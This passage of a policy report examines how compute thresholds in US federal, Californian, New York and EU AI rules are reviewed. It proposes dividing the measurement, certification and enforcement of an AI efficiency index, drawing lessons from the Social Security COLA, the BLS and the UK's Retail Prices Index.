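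Having assessors chosen by the Defense Department check the NSA's work would probably improve the tests, but the department also runs the NSA. The assessors' findings would presumably stay classified too, so a developer or a European regulator still couldn't check them.

Foreign trust is another reason to prefer a civilian body. Daniel Remler of CNAS accepts that the NSA has the technical capacity but thinks its central role could send the wrong message to allies interested in American technology. He calls it "a mystery" that the Commerce Department's centre isn't at least a co-lead. The European Commission could also hardly cite a classified NSA assessment when revising its own threshold.

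The NSA is a defensible choice for cyber tests, provided the government publishes what triggers a review. But there is little reason to keep an efficiency figure secret, because researchers already estimate it from benchmark scores and compute counts, and they improve their estimates through public debate. Companies' compute records do need protection, but tax and statistics offices protect business data without classifying the totals. The White House reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments only days after Trump signed the order, so a civilian publisher needs a legal right to publish.

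### California's yearly review

California is the only American jurisdiction known to have a compute threshold with a fixed date for reviewing it. The governor approved the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025).

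Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had revenue of more than $500 million the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A smaller developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about each new model. The revenue test addresses much of Heim and Koessler's worry about start-ups and academics, because a lower compute threshold wouldn't by itself put the heaviest duties on them.

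It would also affect old models less than a lower threshold in Europe would. The National Law Review explains that developers must publish their transparency reports when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A model released years ago could therefore exceed a lowered threshold without needing a new report, unless its developer substantially modified it.

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's tracker entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, confirms that date, names the Legislature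 as the recipient and lists further reports every year with no end date.

The department's instructions leave open whether the threshold should rise or fall. Singer and Phillips-Robins link the yearly report to the danger that efficiency gains will produce riskier models below 10^26 FLOP, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But under the statute, the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the compute used by the most advanced models grows four- to five-fold a year, that wording supports a higher threshold. The department could reasonably recommend either, but its report would be more useful to the Legislature if it explained the choice and gave both figures.

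An uncertified efficiency figure would still count as evidence here. The department must consider the scientific literature and "widely accepted national and international standards", and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) also lists stakeholder feedback as a factor. The clause doesn't name the US centre or any other federal institute. A public efficiency study by the centre or AISI could therefore inform the department in the same way as one by Epoch AI, and the Legislature would decide how much weight to give it. The department can't use the NSA's threshold without being able to read it.

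It is doubtful whether the department can keep the threshold up to date. Its main business is the state government's computer systems, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, raises the same doubt in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation fears that a fixed figure will miss capable new models while still flagging old, inefficient ones. It says that efficiency often doubles every 16 months, or about 1.7× a year, which is slower than any of the central estimates for language models compared earlier. The 16-month figure matches Hernandez and Brown's result for image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. A busy official could easily pick up the same number, which shows how hard it is to keep the threshold current.

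The department would also have to find its own data. Singer and Phillips-Robins say SB 53 makes developers publish information such as intended uses, languages and risk assessments. Their list doesn't include training compute, so the department will probably have to rely on outside estimates or ask companies to volunteer figures.

The Legislature's timetable adds a long delay. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, so any change based on the first report will likely take effect then, 27 months after the governor signed SB 53. Over those 27 months, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen by a factor of 12 if efficiency improves 3× a year, or by a factor of 57 at 6× a year. Training compute at the frontier will have grown between 23- and 38-fold if it keeps growing at its recent pace. The EU's procedure is faster, taking less than a year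 for each revision. However, legislators have to defend their choice in public, and they can hear from the companies it affects.

Governor Gavin Newsom added to the pressure for broader changes in November 2026, when he released recommendations from a four-person expert panel. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a power to shut down dangerous systems, licences for auditors, and state standards that refer to national and international ones, but no new compute threshold. As with the auditors in the draft Great American AI Act, the auditors' licences could require checks of training compute, which would give the department better data.

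Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which is separate from training compute. This disclosure could give early warning of faster efficiency gains, since automated research is one way to find better training methods.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes deciding which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law. If Clayton's group requires incident reports at the federal level, California's emergency services office may accept them in place of its own, provided the standards are similar. That provision covers only incident reports, so the 10^26 threshold would remain.

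### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act is the better known. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

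The distillation clause covers some efficient models without needing an efficiency index. A developer who trains a small model on a leading model's output would come under the law even though the training uses far less than 10^26 FLOP. But the regulator has to know that distillation took place, and the clause doesn't cover models that are efficient because of better algorithms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, so the final law may treat such models differently. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

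The signed act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year. That office would be the obvious place to review the threshold, but it is unconfirmed whether it may change the figure, or whether Illinois's SB 315 gives anyone that power. A number written into a statute normally stays the same until the legislature amends it, unless the statute lets an agency change it. It is also unconfirmed whether the act or SB 315 refers to a federal institute.

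If the three states revise their figures separately, a developer could face several compute thresholds in the same country. A shared efficiency study would give the states common evidence, but they could still choose different policies, such as following the frontier or holding capability fixed. They would do better to agree on an aim before they argue over the rate.

### The arrangements compared

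| Arrangement | Basis of the threshold | Who measures | Who decides on changes | Are the reasons public? | What can abolish the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Training compute, 10^26 FLOP | Developers count their own compute | Commerce Secretary | Yes, for the rule proposed in 2024 | A new president's order, as happened in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 (since June 2026) | Cyber capability, at a classified level | Agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA | NSA director | No | Another presidential order |
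| California's SB 53 | Training compute, 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue for most duties | Developers count compute, and the Department of Technology reviews the evidence | Legislature and governor | Yes, in a yearly report to the Legislature | A new state law, or a federal law that overrides it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute, 10^26 FLOP in the bill of June 2025 | Developers count their own compute | Legislature and governor, unless the act gives an agency the job (unconfirmed) | Yes, for a change made by statute | A new state law, or a federal law that overrides it |
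| Illinois's SB 315 | A framework similar to California's (exact figure unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Legislature and governor, unless the act gives an agency the job (unconfirmed) | Yes, for a change made by statute | A new state law, or a federal law that overrides it |

The states' arrangements are harder to abolish than either federal one, but Congress could replace them. De Mooy notes that the draft Great American AI Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the draft would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, California's department could lose its yearly review. The compute threshold would be back in federal law, and only Congress could change it unless the act gave an agency that power. Under Biden's order, a Commerce Secretary could have changed the figure alone.

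## Dividing measurement, certification and legal effect between bodies

The body that enforces a compute threshold shouldn't also certify the efficiency figure used to adjust it, because that figure determines the enforcer's workload. In the 2023 model counts cited at the start, a threshold ten times lower covers almost five times as many models. An enforcer as short of staff as the EU AI Office would greatly reduce its workload by certifying slow efficiency progress.

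An agency that both sets the efficiency figure and enforces the threshold could bias the figure without falsifying anything. Serious estimates differ so widely that an official could choose the method that gives the lowest figure and have respectable reasons for the choice. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the official chose it for those reasons or to reduce the agency's workload. An enforcer that wants a bigger budget could instead favor a high figure, which would give it more models to supervise. In either case, a company that objected to the figure could argue in court that the people who produced it had an interest in the result.

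An institute such as AISI has no caseload to protect, but it depends on developers for early access to models, which gives it a reason to prefer a low efficiency figure. It may also be tempted to report fast progress, because alarming trends help it win money from ministers. These pressures are less direct than a growing caseload, but they affect the people who do the measuring, and a small bias is hardest to notice at the measurement stage.

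Governments already split this kind of work between bodies for the price indexes used to set payments to pensioners and bondholders. The American system works quickly and almost automatically, while the British one has taken more than a decade to correct a known flaw.

### Social Security's yearly increase

Social Security is the US system of public pensions and disability benefits. Its yearly increase involves three bodies. Congress wrote the formula into law, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) computes the price index, and the Social Security Administration applies the result. The formula, as the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* page sets it out, is:

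$$a = \frac{P_t - P_b}{P_b} \times 100$$

*P*ₜ is the average of the price index for July, August and September of the current year, and *P*_b is the same average for the last year in which an increase took effect. The agency rounds *a* to the nearest tenth of a percent. If prices haven't risen, benefits stay the same.

The base for the latest increase is the 2025 average of 317.265. *The Social Security COLA for 2027 Will Be Largest since 2023* (Richter, 2026) reports that the index rose by 3.40% in the year to July, 3.52% in the year to August and 3.93% in the year to September. Applying those rates to the 2025 monthly values gives a 2026 average of about 328.74, which is 11.48, or 3.6%, above the base. The Social Security Administration announced the 3.6% increase on 14 October 2026, two weeks after the quarter ended. According to its *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase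 for 2027* (2026), nearly 72 million people will receive it from January, and the average retirement benefit will rise by $75 a month.

Nobody at the Social Security Administration had to decide whether a 3.6% benefit increase was affordable. People who think the index measures the wrong thing complain to Congress. CBS News' *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* (2026) describes two bills that would switch to an index of older people's spending, which includes more healthcare. A legislature should likewise decide whether the AI efficiency figure measures catch-up progress or frontier progress, so that the people compiling it don't have to.

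The arrangement depends on the data being published. The Society of Actuaries' *Social Security Changes for 2026* (2025) records that a government shutdown delayed the 2025 announcement of the cost-of-living adjustment by nine days. The BLS never published monthly inflation rates for that October and November, but this did not affect benefits because the formula uses only July to September. An efficiency index would need a rule for years in which no figure is published.

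### What a fixed term protects

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak employment report, accusing her without evidence of manipulating the numbers. The law gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and sets no conditions for removal (Government Executive, 2025). Such a term lets a commissioner stay on when a new president arrives, but doesn't stop that president from dismissing her.

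The BLS's figures seem to have remained sound after its commissioner, McEntarfer, was fired. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence of manipulation. The BLS kept publishing bad news, including large downward revisions a few hours before the Senate confirmed McEntarfer's successor in August 2026. One reason is that the commissioner is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 staff, according to Smith, in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. William Beach, a former commissioner, says in KSL's *White House defends firing of labor official* that a commissioner has no way to rig the jobs numbers.

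A government can still weaken a statistics office without altering its figures. Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts at the BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, and that the agency had to collect fewer prices because it was short of resources.

Congress may not be able to give the head of a certifying body much more protection from dismissal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, despite a law forbidding it. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the only remaining exception is for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that only measures efficiency has a better claim to that exception than one whose certificate imposes new duties on companies. This is another argument for separating measurement from certification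 in the United States, although a court might not accept that claim.

### The Retail Prices Index

The UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) affects pensions, rail fares, student loan interest and payments on index-linked gilts, which are government bonds that protect investors against inflation. Until 2008 the Chancellor of the Exchequer controlled the index's scope and definition, even though his department paid the interest on those bonds. The High Court judge Holgate (2022) wrote in *BT Pension Scheme Trustees Limited v UK Statistics Authority* that no other country gave a minister such control over its main price index.

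The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 made a new UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister, responsible for the Retail Prices Index (RPI). But section 21 let the Chancellor veto some changes to the index. Gilts first issued before July 2002 let their holders demand early repayment if a fundamental change to the RPI harmed them. Before changing the RPI's coverage or basic calculation, the authority had to ask the Bank of England whether the change was fundamental and would materially harm those holders. If the Bank said yes, the authority needed the Chancellor's consent. The veto was meant to protect the public finances from a rush of early repayments, so the bondholders had no vote.

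The main flaw in the RPI is the way it averages price changes. If one item doubles in price and another halves, the RPI's formula takes the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5, which is 1.25, and shows inflation of 25%. Most modern indexes multiply the two changes and take the square root, which gives 1, or no inflation. From 2010 to 2018, this difference added about 0.7 percentage points a year to the RPI compared with the UK's other main index.

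An efficiency index requires the same choice of average. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 a year at one capability level and by a factor of 32 at another, the ordinary average is 17 and the geometric average is 8. A custodian that chose badly might find it hard to change later, as the Statistics Authority did.

The authority's chief statistician consulted on reform in October 2012. The next year the authority withdrew the RPI's status as a "National Statistic", its mark of quality, but kept the formula because so many contracts relied on it. In February 2019 it decided to bring the methods of a better index into the RPI. The Bank's deputy governor replied on 4 March (Broadbent, 2019, *Response from the Bank of England (Section 21)*). The Bank considered the change harmful to holders of the old gilts, so the decision went to the Chancellor. In September he refused to allow the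 change before 2025. After a consultation, his successor refused to allow it before 2030, when the last of the old gilts matures.

The earliest date for the change is now February 2030, more than seventeen years after the consultation began. The veto accounts for eleven of those years and the authority's caution for most of the rest, so a better consent rule would not have prevented the whole delay.

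Five pension funds then sued over the change, which they expected to cut the value of index-linked gilts by £90 billion to £100 billion. They argued that the authority should have considered the effect on people with investments and pensions linked to the RPI. Holgate disagreed, holding that Parliament had set up the authority to protect the quality of statistics and that weighing winners against losers would "distort, if not undermine" its independence. An AI enforcer has to weigh winners against losers constantly, which is a good reason for a different body to certify the figure.

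### Three roles for an efficiency index

The legislature would write the formula into law, an AI safety institute would measure the efficiency gain, and a statistics office or national metrology institute would certify it. Metrology institutes specialize in the science of measurement and are good at calibration and stating uncertainty. But a statistics office seems the better choice, because much of the work involves confidential company data, averages and release dates.

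With the cap of 2 suggested earlier, the rule could be:

$$T_t = \frac{T_{t-1}}{\min(2,\ m_t)}$$

*T*ₜ is the threshold in year *t*, and *m*ₜ is the smallest yearly gain the certifier considers well supported, with a minimum of 1. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the certifier supports a gain of at least 3×. The cap applies, so the threshold falls to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the next year's evidence supports only 1.4×, the threshold falls to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

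If no figure appears in the third year, the law could apply the last factor again, which would lower the threshold to about 2.6 × 10^24. A minister or company could then no longer freeze the threshold by delaying the figure. The law should not allow a factor to be reused two years in a row, because an outdated estimate could keep lowering the threshold for years.

The scheme also needs a rule for correcting errors. The UK Statistics Authority's *Exemption for ONS from Principle 2 Practice 7* (2015) exempts the RPI from the usual practice of correcting mistakes promptly. Developers would also want a published threshold to stay fixed while they train a model, but an uncorrected error in a compounding index affects every later year. The certifier could leave past thresholds alone and correct the next factor. For example, if it certified 2× when the right figure was 1.5×, and the following year's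 gain is also 1.5×, it would certify 1.125× that year, so that the two factors multiply to the correct 2.25×.

The certifier would recompute the institute's result from the raw data, check that the institute had followed its published method, and release the figure on a date fixed in advance. The enforcer, like the Social Security Administration, would apply the new threshold but have no say over it. But the enforcer may be the only body that can compel companies to report their compute, as the AI Office is in Europe. The law would have to require the enforcer to collect the data and pass them on, because otherwise the enforcer could slow the index down by collecting them badly.

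Britain could try part of this without a new act. AISI is part of a government department, so its figures count as official statistics under the 2007 Act. A minister could ask the Statistics Authority to assess an AISI efficiency figure against its code of practice. If the figure complied, the authority would have to designate it a National Statistic. The authority already keeps the staff who assess statistics separate from those who produce them.

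That designation would vouch for the quality of the work but would not guarantee that the figure is correct. Losing it also has no automatic effect, and the RPI is still used to set payments more than a decade after losing it. A law that used the efficiency figure should therefore accept it only while the designation lasts.

In the EU, the AI Office or the Commission's research service could measure and Eurostat could certify. The European Parliament and the Council would probably have to put the formula into Article 51, since a delegated act might not be enough. Dividing the work would be harder in the US because NIST, the national metrology institute, also contains the centre that would do the measuring, so it would be certifying its own work. The BLS would be more independent of the centre, but the same president can dismiss the heads of both. Dividing the work deals with conflicts of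 interest but does much less about pressure from a shared superior.

### Epoch AI as supplier or check

An institute could build on the work of Epoch AI, which already publishes compute estimates, benchmark results and research on efficiency. Epoch AI could supply the efficiency figure under contract, or produce a separate one for comparison.

Epoch is a non-profit that relies largely on philanthropic grants, but it has also taken money from AI companies. Google DeepMind funded its *Rosetta Stone* paper, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. A company that disliked the figure could also object to the grants, since some foundations that fund AI research want tighter rules. This funding doesn't show that Epoch's estimates are biased, and Epoch routinely publishes its data and methods, which makes bias easier to find. But a donor can stop paying, and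 Epoch has no duty to produce a figure every year.

Epoch's limited access to data is a bigger problem. It can't compel companies to answer, so it works from what they publish and estimates the rest. In its count of models above 10^23 FLOP, almost two in five candidates were uncertain. An official index would need much better coverage, particularly of the efficient models that set the trend.

Epoch would be more useful as a check than as the only supplier. The law could require the certifier to publicly explain any large difference between the official figure and the main outside estimates. But this comparison would mean little if the institute had bought its compute data from Epoch, because both figures would contain the same errors. In that case, training experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues provide a better test, since the researchers know exactly how much compute they used.

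### Staff, changes of method and secretive companies

Statistics offices have few people who know how to train a language model. Dividing the work mostly solves this problem, because the institute does the measurement and the certifier only has to understand it well enough to reject a bad figure. The certifier would still need a few specialists, perhaps on loan from universities, or it would approve whatever it received. An office as depleted as the BLS would also need extra money, or the new work would take resources from its existing figures.

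The method will need frequent changes as developers find new ways to train models and old benchmarks become too easy. Dividing responsibility could make those changes harder, because every additional body can delay or block them. The RPI illustrates this risk. Statisticians made many smaller changes to it between 1993 and 2013, such as adding foreign holidays and improving the way they measured car prices, but they ran into trouble when a change threatened a large group of investors and a minister had a veto.

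An AI law should therefore fix the aim, the cap and the release date, and leave the method to the institute and the certifier. Nobody whose duties or budget depend on the figure should have a veto. The 2007 Act also has a useful safeguard against quiet interference, which is that the Statistics Authority's board must publish its reasons and put them before Parliament if it rejects its chief statistician's advice on methods.

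The cap helps more than dividing the roles does. Any supported gain above 2× has the same effect, so companies have little reason to contest most changes of method. Disputes would matter mainly when the evidence pointed to a gain close to 2× or below it.

Neither the cap nor the division solves the problem that the data come from a few secretive companies. Britain's price indexes cover around 700 goods and services with prices from many shops, so one shop's refusal to answer hardly matters, but in MIRI's data one model can change an estimate several-fold. A certifier can tell the institute that a model is missing, but it can't certify a compute figure that the developer has never disclosed. Only a reporting law like the one suggested for Britain would fill that gap.
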